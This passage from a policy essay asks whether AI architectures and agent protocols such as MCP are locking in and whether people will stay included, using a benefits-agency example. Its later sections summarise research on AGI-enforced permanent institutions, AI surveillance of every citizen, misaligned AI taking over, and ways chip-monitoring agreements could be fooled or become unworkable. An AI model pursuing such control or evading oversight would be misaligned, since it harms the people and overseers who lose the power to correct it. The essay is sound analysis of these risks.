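| $3 | A chip developer, at high volume | 1 set in 60 |
| $5 | The same developer, at moderate volume | 1 set in 36 |
| $15 | The National Captioning Institute, upper estimate | 1 set in 12 |
| $20 | The EIA, upper estimate | 1 set in 9 |

Congress counted more than 24 million Americans who were deaf or hearing-impaired, about one in ten. If they bought a tenth of all televisions and used captions on them, the mandate would save money under every estimate except the EIA's highest. Other people used captions too. Asian and Latino Americans bought nearly 40 per cent of decoders in the late 1980s, perhaps because captions helped them learn English.

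These prices are rough evidence for the claim about early design. The $180 is a shop price, while the EIA's figures are costs to manufacturers. More importantly, both options existed at the same time, so the difference shows that a mass-produced component costs less than a separate accessory, but not what a mandate would have cost in 1980. Waiting may even have helped, since Congress acted only after finding that manufacturers could build decoders into new sets "at a nominal cost by 1991".

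For mobile phones, there are no comparable figures for an early rule and a late one. The FCC applied its requirements to new models, so nobody had to repair phones already in use. By August 2022, about 93 per cent of manufacturers' models were compatible, and the FCC expected reaching 100 per cent to add very little cost. Late action seems to have been cheap for manufacturers by then.

Late inclusion was more expensive for carriers, which had to keep their analogue networks running, and for hearing-aid users, who had a poor choice of phones. There were more than 6 million hearing-aid users, according to the FCC (2003). Analogue service often cost more, had fewer features and drained batteries faster. Employees could not always choose their work phones.

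Nokia offered a cheaper retrofit in 1998, a loop worn around the neck that kept the phone away from the hearing aid. This gateway eliminated the buzzing for some people, but it helped only people whose hearing aids had telecoils. Older users in particular could find its small parts hard to handle, an inconvenience not reflected in the accessory's price.

The evidence therefore only weakly supports the usual claim that retrofitting costs companies more. The stronger argument for acting early is that exclusion harms people while they wait for access. The mobile-phone case suggests that this harm should count in deciding when to act, even when companies can add access cheaply later.

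### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Television and phone companies needed human customers, including people with hearing loss. By 2002, a telecommunications trade association was pointing to the business value of adding these customers to its members' networks. Even so, the FCC concluded that the market would not ensure adequate access, because hearing-aid users were only a small percentage of mobile customers. A company that supplies AI agents to a benefits agency has even less reason to consider claimants, because its customer is the agency. Commercial pressure to include people would be weaker still in systems that did not need them.

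Television captioning technology also changed more slowly than AI protocols do. The caption rules of 1990 relied on a signal format described in 1980, and manufacturers had almost three years to prepare. MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, has existed for less time than that. A rule tied to one version of a message format could be out of date before it took effect.

Tests of whether a device is accessible can go wrong. In 2021 the FCC adopted a standard that included volume control for mobile phones. An industry group later reported that none of the phones it tested could pass, because the test used a pulsed noise that many phones' speech software did not handle like a voice. The FCC partly waived the requirement and allowed a temporary test, which will expire in September 2027, according to an FCC (2026) notice. Human review would be harder to test, because an inspector would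 have to measure whether the reviewer had read a file properly and felt free to overturn the decision.

A decoder chip is a one-time expense of a few dollars, and each one costs less as more are made. Human review takes time for every case, so an agency that receives ten times as many appeals will need roughly ten times as many hours of review. This gives the agency a continuing reason to skimp on review, a reason television manufacturers did not have once the chip was in the set.

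## How close is AI to a single dominant architecture?

The mobile-phone case shows how much can depend on setting a rule before most people have adopted a technology. AI has passed that stage in only some layers. Almost every well-known language model uses the same basic technique, and nearly all the large suppliers have adopted the same agent protocol. But the companies that make the models keep overtaking one another, and there is not yet an AI system that enforces institutions.

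### Model design

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design today's chatbots are based on, in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its central step, attention, compares each token with every earlier one to determine which of them matter. This works well, but a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. In each layer of the model, 1,000 tokens need about 500,000 comparisons and 10,000 tokens need about 50 million.

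Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that some research ideas win because they suit the chips and software available at the time, so a design can get far ahead without being the best. Neural networks, for example, had most of their main ingredients by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly. They took off around 2012, once researchers had learned to run them on graphics chips made for video games. Hooker cites a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

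Hooker also warned that more specialised chips would make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. Transformers suit graphics chips because they can process all the tokens of a training text at once, and chipmakers have since adapted their products to transformers. In 2022 the chip designer Nvidia added a component called the Transformer Engine to its main AI chip. Each such improvement gives developers another reason to stay with transformers, which is a case of increasing returns.

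Even so, rivals have appeared. State-space models, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known, keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens, so a text ten times as long takes only ten times the computation. The summary has a fixed size and can lose details, so developers often build hybrids that keep some attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, include hybrids with nine Mamba layers for each attention layer. Alibaba used a similar mix in its Qwen3.5 models in February 2026, and Nvidia uses one in its Nemotron 3 models.

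The largest seller of AI chips builds hybrids, so its hardware probably doesn't rule them out. But Mamba's inventors had to adapt their architecture to the hardware. They designed it around the way graphics chips move data, and in 2024 they rewrote its calculations as matrix multiplications, which these chips do fastest. Computer makers similarly fitted a new design to what people already had when they kept the QWERTY keyboard.

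The Chinese company MiniMax went the other way, using a hybrid for its M1 model in 2025 and returning to full attention for M2 later that year. Its engineers said that the methods that need less computation did worse on multi-step reasoning and had less mature software. Hooker's argument would predict the software problem, but the weaker reasoning suggests that attention also wins on merit.

Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks and fill in many of them at once over several rounds, instead of writing one token after another. This can be much faster. The start-up Inception released a commercial reasoning model of this kind, Mercury 2, in February 2026. However, most diffusion language models still use a transformer.

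Attention therefore remains dominant, although pure transformers have become somewhat less so. Outsiders can't measure this precisely because the leading American developers don't publish their full designs. Fortunately for the claimant in the benefits office, the agency could replace a transformer with a hybrid without asking the hospitals to change anything, since both kinds of model take in and produce text. The choice between them would matter more to the person reviewing her case if one kind left a better record of its reasons.

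### Chips, clouds and models

Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with chips designed by Google and Amazon providing much of the rest. Nvidia's rival AMD has made billion-dollar deals with several AI developers and cloud companies, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A customer who leaves Nvidia may have to rewrite software built for its chips, which protects Nvidia's lead even when a rival's chip is as good.

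The cloud market is less concentrated. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 per cent of spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. These figures cover all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

ChatGPT has led other AI assistants since its release, but its lead is shrinking. Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT received about 87 per cent of visits to AI assistants' websites in January 2025 and about 65 per cent a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6 to over 20 per cent. These figures leave out mobile apps and assistants built into other products, so shares of total use may differ.

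The leader in model quality changes much more often. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, the leader changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks (Epoch AI, 2026). Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) put the best open models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best models overall.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that one company has already won, because in Arthur's model a technology that has locked in keeps extending its lead. But that lead is in adopters, and a company can have the most users without having the best AI model. The count of 17 also includes cases in which the lead passed back and forth between the same few firms. Entering the market is expensive for newcomers. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025)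 reports that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

A company that leads at one layer may gain influence over another. In September 2026 Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 18 million users, who have shared at least 3 million models, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* Investigators have also explored whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce chips to customers who bought its other products. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, and Nvidia has promised that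 Hugging Face will keep supporting rival chips and clouds. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

Anyone with permission can copy a model's files from Hugging Face to another site. But many programs look for models on Hugging Face by default, so developers who leave would have to change those programs or persuade other people to look elsewhere.

A dispute over the coding tool Cursor shows the risk of depending on a supplier. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI business, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. Later that month, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to the tool on 12 November, saying it could not trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It gave eleven weeks' notice, the longest the contract provided.

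OpenAI reversed the plan and extended access when the deadline arrived, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, the two companies made a new agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement gives more developers access to OpenAI's most capable models through the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds protections against misuse.

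Cursor's users were never completely dependent on OpenAI, because the tool also offered other companies' models. A benefits agency might find eleven weeks much too short, because it would have to choose another model and test it on thousands of old claims before using it on new ones. The agency would also have far less bargaining power than SpaceX.

### A model in which the leaders' advantage shrinks

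Four months is a small lead, but it could grow if the largest companies keep increasing their spending. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the lead will eventually shrink even if they do. It compares a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year.

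They measure quality by loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token. If *C* is the effective amount of computation used in training, the loss is

*L* = 1.7 + 1070 / *C*^0.155

No amount of computation can bring the loss below 1.7. Ten times as much computation removes only about 30 per cent of whatever loss remains above that floor, so the leader has less and less to gain. If both developers start with $1,000, the formula gives these results:

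| Years since the start | Leader's spending on one model | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | about $200 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then narrows, even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by the tenth year. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years. If the leader's spending grew by 2.4 times a year, the rate Schön and colleagues report for the rise in training costs, the largest gap would be about 0.15 instead of 0.20.

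People who only want to use a model should catch up sooner, because the price of running one of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues checked this against test scores up to 2025 and found that models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens were quickly approaching the best. Their evidence on training is weaker because they had no data on what most developers spent and used model size instead. By that measure, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

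The result also depends on both developers training their models to predict the same fixed body of human text. Developers now train models partly by trial and error on tasks with answers that a program can check, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their analysis applies to this kind of training. A small gap in loss may also hide a large difference in ability. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and the leader's model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time while the cheaper model does so 90 per cent of the time. The leader's model will complete the job correctly about 36 per cent of the time, and the cheaper one about 12 per cent.

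If they are right, time is short for a different reason from the one Stanger gives. They describe a "governance window" in which regulators can target the few organisations that have the most powerful models. That window closes as powerful models become cheap and widespread. A rule that bound model developers, like the one that made television manufacturers install caption decoders, would then be harder to enforce. But a legislature could instead require the benefits agency to provide human review, and cheaper models would not increase the number of agencies it had to supervise.

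### Agent protocols

Agents need to reach many different tools, and a common protocol reduces the work of connecting them. Connecting 10 models to 1,000 tools individually takes 10,000 connections, but a shared protocol takes only 1,010 implementations, one for each model and tool. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in a Japanese trade publication, uses this reasoning to explain the rapid spread of MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools.

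Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers were downloading MCP's software kits over 400 million times a month by July 2026, four times as often as at the start of the year. Downloads exaggerate adoption because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same kit. Tool calls are a better sign of adoption, and ChatGPT's users made 98 times as many through MCP in August 2026 as in January, according to @IT's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域*. The same article announces a $250 official MCP exam. Engineers who pay to take it have one more reason to prefer MCP.

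MCP has also spread across political boundaries that chips and models have not crossed. In September 2026, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched a platform for companies that want to run agents. The blog post *Ungovernable By Definition* points out that the three platforms use different processors and models, and that Huawei's runs entirely on Huawei chips. All three use MCP to connect to tools.

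Google's A2A connects agents to one another, so it complements MCP more than it competes with it. By April 2026, A2A had reached version 1.0 and more than 150 organisations supported it.

Google and Anthropic no longer control their protocols alone. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Shared control makes it harder for one company to change MCP for its own benefit, but the members are mostly firms that build or sell AI systems, and people in the disability claimant's position have no obvious representative among them.

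NIST, the US standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led open protocols, and has asked for comments on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. The US National Security Agency published guidance on MCP in May. This work mainly concerns security and whether systems can work together.

### What MCP requires for human approval

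MCP recommends human approval of tool calls but does not require it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. In technical specifications, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason, unlike "MUST", which marks a requirement. The specification also lets developers choose how users interact with tools. The July 2026 revision, the largest so far, kept the human approval clause from the previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

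The clause protects the person using the agent. In the benefits office, an official who runs the agency's agent might get the chance to stop it before it requests a hospital record. The claimant does not use that agent, and she needs a way to challenge a decision after the agency makes it. The specification's rules for tools include no appeal step. A2A lets an agent pause a task and mark it "input-required", but another program can supply the input.

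The July revision did make human review easier to build. Previously, a tool that needed an answer from a person usually had to keep a connection open while it waited. Now it can reply that it needs input and end the connection, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. When the person answers, perhaps the next day, the agent sends the request again with the answer attached. The agency could use this to make its records system wait for an official's approval before saving a refusal.

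TinyFish's company newsletter *the protocol learned to stop and ask* cites the National Security Agency's warning that MCP does not itself prevent a repeated request from taking effect again. Without a safeguard, an agency could pay the same claim twice.

An agency could provide appeals without any change to MCP by offering a tool called "request human review", which a claimant's agent could find and use like any other tool. But another agency might give its tool a different name, ask for different information or offer no such tool. A shared extension to the protocol would standardize names and formats, though it would not solve problems of law or staffing.

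MCP's developers have shown that they can still make large changes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, which had let a server remember a connection from one request to the next. According to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), features that are due to be dropped will keep working for at least twelve months, but some developers will have to adapt their software. An optional message for human review would be a small addition compared with these changes.

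### Why the leading firm can change while the protocol stays

AI could become locked in to a common protocol even if the leading company changes often, because a shared protocol makes it easier to switch models but not to replace the protocol itself.

Suppose the benefits agency's system uses 40 tools, and that connecting a model takes five days of work and connecting a tool takes three. If the agency keeps MCP, it can replace its model in five days. Replacing MCP as well would take 125 days, because the agency would also have to reconnect all 40 tools. Even then, the new system could not check medical records until the hospitals adopted the same protocol.

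Competition between models can also strengthen the protocol. A new company trying to win the leader's customers will support the protocol those customers already use, so every successful challenger adds to the protocol's network. The same thing happened on the web, where Netscape, Internet Explorer and Chrome each led the browser market for a time, but all used the same basic protocol to fetch pages.

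The publisher Tim O'Reilly writes that before MCP, AI companies were in a winner-takes-all race to become the platform for everyone else, and that afterwards the market looked more like the web, with room for many winners. He also cites the writer Venkatesh Rao's warning that protocols are nearly impossible to dislodge once established. His example is the email protocol SMTP, which dates from 1982 and has outlasted many competitors. Two years is too short to tell whether MCP will last as well, and O'Reilly allows that another protocol may replace it.

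A shared model design can similarly persist when the leading company changes. If every leading company uses attention, developers will keep improving the chips and software for it whichever company is ahead.

### Is the architecture being settled now?

Stanger, whose essay appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 2026, thinks a few companies are settling the architecture now. She expects the objection that people will soon run powerful AI on their own computers. Nvidia and Microsoft have announced a laptop chip that can run a model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Stanger replies that the company that writes an agent's permissions, and can revise them, still controls the agent when it runs on someone's own laptop. This fits the evidence from protocols, since changing where a model runs does not change the rules it follows.

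She also criticises a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an American standards body that would test powerful models before their release. She argues that a model could pass every test and still become part of a system that people cannot leave or influence. Her point also holds for human inclusion, because a test for dangerous abilities would not show whether a claimant could reach a person.

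Stanger's alternative is a federation of small AI systems run by libraries and other local institutions. The systems would connect through open protocols, and users would have a right to take their data elsewhere. Each system would end after a limited term unless its community voted to keep it. She estimates that 100 to 150 institutions could start the federation for $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and that a full national version would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five. Her essay does not show how she calculated these figures.

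Her account of users' dependence on particular companies is less convincing. The lead in model quality changes often, and open models are only a few months behind. Users can even move some of the personal context she thinks they cannot, without relying on data-portability law. In March 2026, Anthropic began letting users bring memories into Claude by asking their previous assistant to write them out, though they lose whatever it leaves out.

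In the table below, a layer is "closed" if a rule to keep people included could no longer change it at a cost society would accept. MCP is dominant, but it is still open by this test.

| Layer | Degree of dominance | Switching cost | What would show that the layer had closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design | High for attention; hybrids are spreading | Low for users, higher for developers | Developers reject designs that leave better records for reviewers because chips and software can't support them |
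| Chips | High: Nvidia supplies over half of AI computing capacity | High, because of software written for its chips | Buyers stay with Nvidia for years despite much cheaper and equally capable rivals |
| Clouds, models and assistants | Moderate: a few large firms, with frequent changes of leader in model quality | Low for casual users, higher for agencies that must retest their systems | One supplier refuses to support human review, and agencies cannot afford to leave |
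| Agent protocols | High for MCP in connecting agents to tools; A2A has wide support for connecting agents to one another | High for leaving MCP, probably low for adding an optional message | The governing body adopts a review message, but most existing systems cannot carry it and their owners will not update them |

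## Could advanced AI make lock-in permanent?

None of today's AI layers has permanently closed, and most older lock-ins ended. People replaced their phones and direct-current equipment, and microwave transmission helped break up a telephone monopoly. Political arrangements also end, because rulers die and the people who serve them change their minds.

Some writers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these ways out of lock-in. If they are right, a benefits system that excludes people could keep doing so long after its designers have died.

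### Why regimes have not lasted

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They start with why governments have failed to preserve themselves or their values. Foreign powers invade, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders age and die, and their successors want different things. New technology favours new ideas, as printing favoured Protestantism. Soldiers and police also launch coups or let others do so.

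AGI could weaken several of the forces that can end a regime. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI officials would not age. Once people had discovered every important technology, no new invention could upset the existing order. A ruler whose army and police consisted of loyal AI systems would not need the loyalty of human soldiers.

The evidence that ageing limits dictatorships is weaker than one might expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and his co-authors, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for other reasons before old age ends their rule, so the argument for permanent lock-in depends more on loyal AI soldiers than on immortal leaders.

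### A constitution with an AI to enforce it

Suppose a government wants one rule about disability benefits to hold forever. It might be "anyone can appeal to a person" or "every refusal is final". Finnveden and his co-authors describe methods that would work equally well for either rule:

1. **Store the meaning of the rule.** A written constitution can't answer questions its authors never considered. The government could instead train an AGI to understand the rule and its purpose, then ask it about new cases.
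2. **Keep copies.** The government stores the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy it.
3. **Give it power.** AI systems that follow the constitution run the agency, the police and the army.
4. **Check successors against the original.** Working AI systems have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. The government therefore restarts an untouched copy of the original, explains the situation to it and asks whether it approves of what the newer systems are doing.

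Storing the AGI accurately is the easy part. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 per cent. An earthquake could damage every copy in one building, so the copies have to be far apart.

Checking successors is harder. The original AGI would need to learn a lot about the new world before it could judge a case, and whoever briefed it could slant the facts. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest restarting several copies, giving them the evidence in different orders and letting them argue. They know of no convincing objection to the possibility of complete stability, but they cannot rule out every way an AI system's goals might drift. A very cautious regime could also forbid its AI systems to consider troublesome arguments, or stop philosophy and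 technological progress altogether, which would make its rule safer from change but would be a terrible loss.

The scheme requires people to solve the alignment problem, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. The authors think this would be easier for a regime than for today's developers, because human-level AI would be enough and a regime without rivals could use slow, expensive methods. If alignment fails, they expect AI systems with the wrong goals to take over, which would not restore the old ways out of lock-in either.

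A regime would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. In the most extreme case, a separate AI system would watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 for a year. Estimates of how fast computing prices have fallen range from 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. If prices kept falling at those rates for two more decades, watching one person for a year would cost between about $1 and $2,400. Much less surveillance would probably be enough.

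These claims are about what AGI would make feasible, and the authors say much less about whether anyone would want to create such an institution. They conclude that it could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

A permanent institution could also protect people's inclusion. Finnveden and his co-authors think it might be good to make an institution that can change only through a few approved means, such as democratic votes. An AGI could then enforce people's power to amend the rules, including rules that turned out badly. A constitution that permanently fixed today's best guess about how appeals should work would be much riskier, because nobody could correct it later.

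### How a short hold on power could become a long one

The philosopher William MacAskill, writing for Forethought in 2025, builds on this argument. He describes seven developments that could make early events matter for a very long time. Four of them would give people more control over the future:

- AGI could enforce institutions, as described above.
- People could live indefinitely, or leave digital copies of themselves in charge.
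- They could design their successors, both AI systems and children, to share their values.
- They could alter their own minds so that no argument would ever change certain beliefs.

The other three would reduce disruption. Major technological discoveries would eventually run out, power might become concentrated in one country or group, and defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else.

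Designing successors is perhaps the most troubling of these for human inclusion. If a regime could choose its citizens' preferences, nobody would demand an appeal to a person, so the regime would not need to suppress such demands.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are. Suppose only two long-run futures were possible, one good and one bad, and they were equally likely. A fall of a third would mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer could typically put the odds at about 79 to 21, either way. This would be a large change for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain. The figure is MacAskill's personal judgement and isn't derived from a model.

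He also argues that nobody needs to achieve permanence in one step. A government that is secure for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on what happens to the risk of losing power, as this invented example shows:

| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting about 10,000 years |
|---|---|
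| 10 per cent in every decade | Practically zero |
| 10 per cent in each term, but each term is twice as long as the last | 35 per cent |
| 10 per cent in the first term, then half the previous risk in each term, with terms doubling in length | 81 per cent |

The government in the second row will still fall eventually, but the one in the third row has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling, because its risks shrink so quickly that their total stays small. MacAskill's argument depends on risks shrinking roughly as they do in the third row. Better surveillance and loyal AI soldiers would lower the risk, but centralisation might create new dangers. Finnveden and his co-authors say cybersecurity is their main source of uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, since a single hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised system.

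If escape velocity is possible, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start the process that leads to lock-in. His example is the American founders, whose constitution has preserved some of their values for more than two centuries. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built AGI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have shaped the very distant future without knowing anything about AI. A right of appeal to a person could conceivably survive in the same way, though most eighteenth-century laws did not.

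### Losing the power to bargain

People could also lose influence without any regime trying to control the future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence restrains institutions even when people aren't making explicit demands through votes or boycotts.

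For more than a century, about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to workers. If AI does most of the work, that share will shrink, and people will be able to do less damage by refusing to cooperate.

Suppose a rule that keeps people included would cost 2 per cent of national income, and the people who want it can credibly threaten to withhold a tenth of their work. While labour accounts for 60 per cent of income, the threatened loss is 6 per cent of income, so granting the rule is cheaper than refusing it. Once labour's share falls to 20 per cent, the threatened loss is only 2 per cent, the same as the cost of the rule. Below that, refusing is cheaper, so in this example people lose their bargaining power while their work still accounts for almost a fifth of income.

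The calculation doesn't depend on the number of AI suppliers. A dozen companies could sell incompatible AI agents to benefits agencies, and each agency could switch supplier every year. If all the agents were cheaper than human officials, agencies would still have a reason to employ fewer people, and claimants would have less to bargain with. This window could therefore close even if no AI architecture became dominant. Open protocols and easy switching, which help with the kinds of lock-in described in earlier sections, might speed this up by making AI cheaper to adopt.

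Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states" as a partial precedent. These governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, so they can give less weight to what citizens want. Norway is a counterexample that remained a democracy after becoming a major oil producer, but it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969. This somewhat supports the case for securing inclusion first.

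The process could be hard to notice. In a simplified simulation in the paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Someone who watched only wages would think workers were becoming more valuable until shortly before they lost their influence.

People may also stop preparing for work they expect AI to take over. A benefits agency that plans to automate appeals in five years has little reason to train new reviewers now. If a court later ordered the agency to provide human review, it might have nobody who could do the job.

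A government can try to compensate people for what they lose in the market, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped depending on them for taxes. Companies that profit from AI would also have more money to spend on lobbying, so people who lost economic influence could lose political influence too.

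They are not optimistic about human-inclusion rules either. They list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible remedy, but expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The incentive to get around such a rule grows with the value it sacrifices.

The argument is less convincing about voting. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Disabled Americans won captions and accessible phones without threatening to strike. People with little economic power have often gained rights through votes, courts and public sympathy. Defenders of the theory can reply that these groups live among workers, who have disabled relatives and expect to grow old themselves. History can't settle this, because every democracy so far has needed many of its citizens to work.

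### Losing the option to restrain AI

Governments might also lose the ability to slow AI down while they decide what to do. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how this could happen. It is about restraining AI development rather than keeping people included, but it gives the most systematic account of how the chance to act could be lost.

Barnett imagines an international agreement that bans the largest training runs and puts all big clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres. He then lists 15 pathways by which such an agreement could become unworkable, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

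| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Someone finds a way to fool the monitoring |
| Limits on training | More efficient methods; new kinds of AI | Training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without human help | | |
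| Politics | | Society depends on AI or supports its growth; geopolitical changes | AI companies' influence; states refuse inspections; weak deterrence |

More efficient methods are a problem because the agreement relies on dangerous models needing many chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, a single chip could train it in the same time after about ten and a half years at the slower rate, or under three years at the faster one.

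Dangerous models are hard to contain because they are easy to copy. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove that to a rival government.

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and they only partly apply to inclusion. All five of the "almost impossible" pathways involve knowledge or software that nobody can recall once it exists, whereas a government can add a missing right of appeal later if it has the will and the money. Society's dependence on AI is more relevant. An agency that could no longer process claims without AI agents would find it expensive to suspend them, even for a month, while it built a system of human review.

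Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training an AI system what it will be able to do. Governments may learn only afterwards that they have crossed a threshold, so he recommends acting early.

In the earlier calculation, waiting was worthwhile only if useful evidence could arrive before the window closed. If it can't, there is little reason to wait. But anyone, including people who want a bad rule, can claim at any time that an invisible threshold is close. This kind of uncertainty justifies cheap precautions better than expensive ones. Barnett's own proposals, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report their models' abilities, are much milder than a halt. He says they would cost relatively little but doesn't give an estimate.

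Some of these measures could also make another kind of lock-in more likely. To keep chips easy to track, Barnett would have fewer sold directly to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. He would also keep chip production concentrated in a few places. Both steps might preserve governments' ability to restrain AI, but they would make it harder for the libraries and local institutions in Stanger's proposed federation to own their hardware.

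### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual-risk scenarios leave out how people would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens disempowerment but not feedback that would slow it. Past technological upheavals have provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

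Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups. He also thinks people may react before AGI arrives. He calls the point at which people react so strongly to an expected technological breakthrough that they change how AI is developed or governed the "social singularity". In that case, predicting that people will be disempowered could help prevent it.

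This is a good objection to any forecast of smooth decline, but a weaker one to the claim that disempowerment is possible, which Jedlička doesn't deny. He grants that the early machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves may reflect survivorship bias. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early.

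Resistance may work only while institutions still depend on people. A strike by human officials could stop a benefits agency today, but not once AI had replaced them. People who want to win inclusion therefore have reason to resist soon.

### Would rival powers keep the future open?

The plan for a constitution enforced by AGI is most convincing when one government or alliance dominates the world. If several powers keep competing, one of them could defeat a regime that had made its own rules permanent, or attract its citizens by setting a better example. Jedlička expects continued differences between the United States, China and the European Union, where stronger worker protections and social security may soften the effects of AI.

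MacAskill replies that competition between countries could stop removing regimes for any of three reasons. One country might gain an overwhelming lead, because a small advantage could grow quickly once AI speeds up its own development. Rivals might sign a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it in both countries. Or defence might become much easier than attack, so that each country could keep its own regime indefinitely.

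The treaty reply works only if each side can inspect the other's AI systems and confirm what they will do. MacAskill expects future research to make this possible in principle. But Barnett's account of restraint identifies many practical obstacles, from secret military data centres to copies of a model that nobody can prove have been deleted. If governments cannot verify a limit on training, they will probably also struggle to verify a permanent treaty.

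Competition does much less to protect people from losing bargaining power. A country that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence. Rivalry between powers could therefore prevent a single permanent constitution and still push every country towards leaving people out.

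### Would owning capital protect people?

People who lose their wages might live on investments instead. If they owned the AI companies, they would share in the profits and could use their shareholder votes to demand a place for people.

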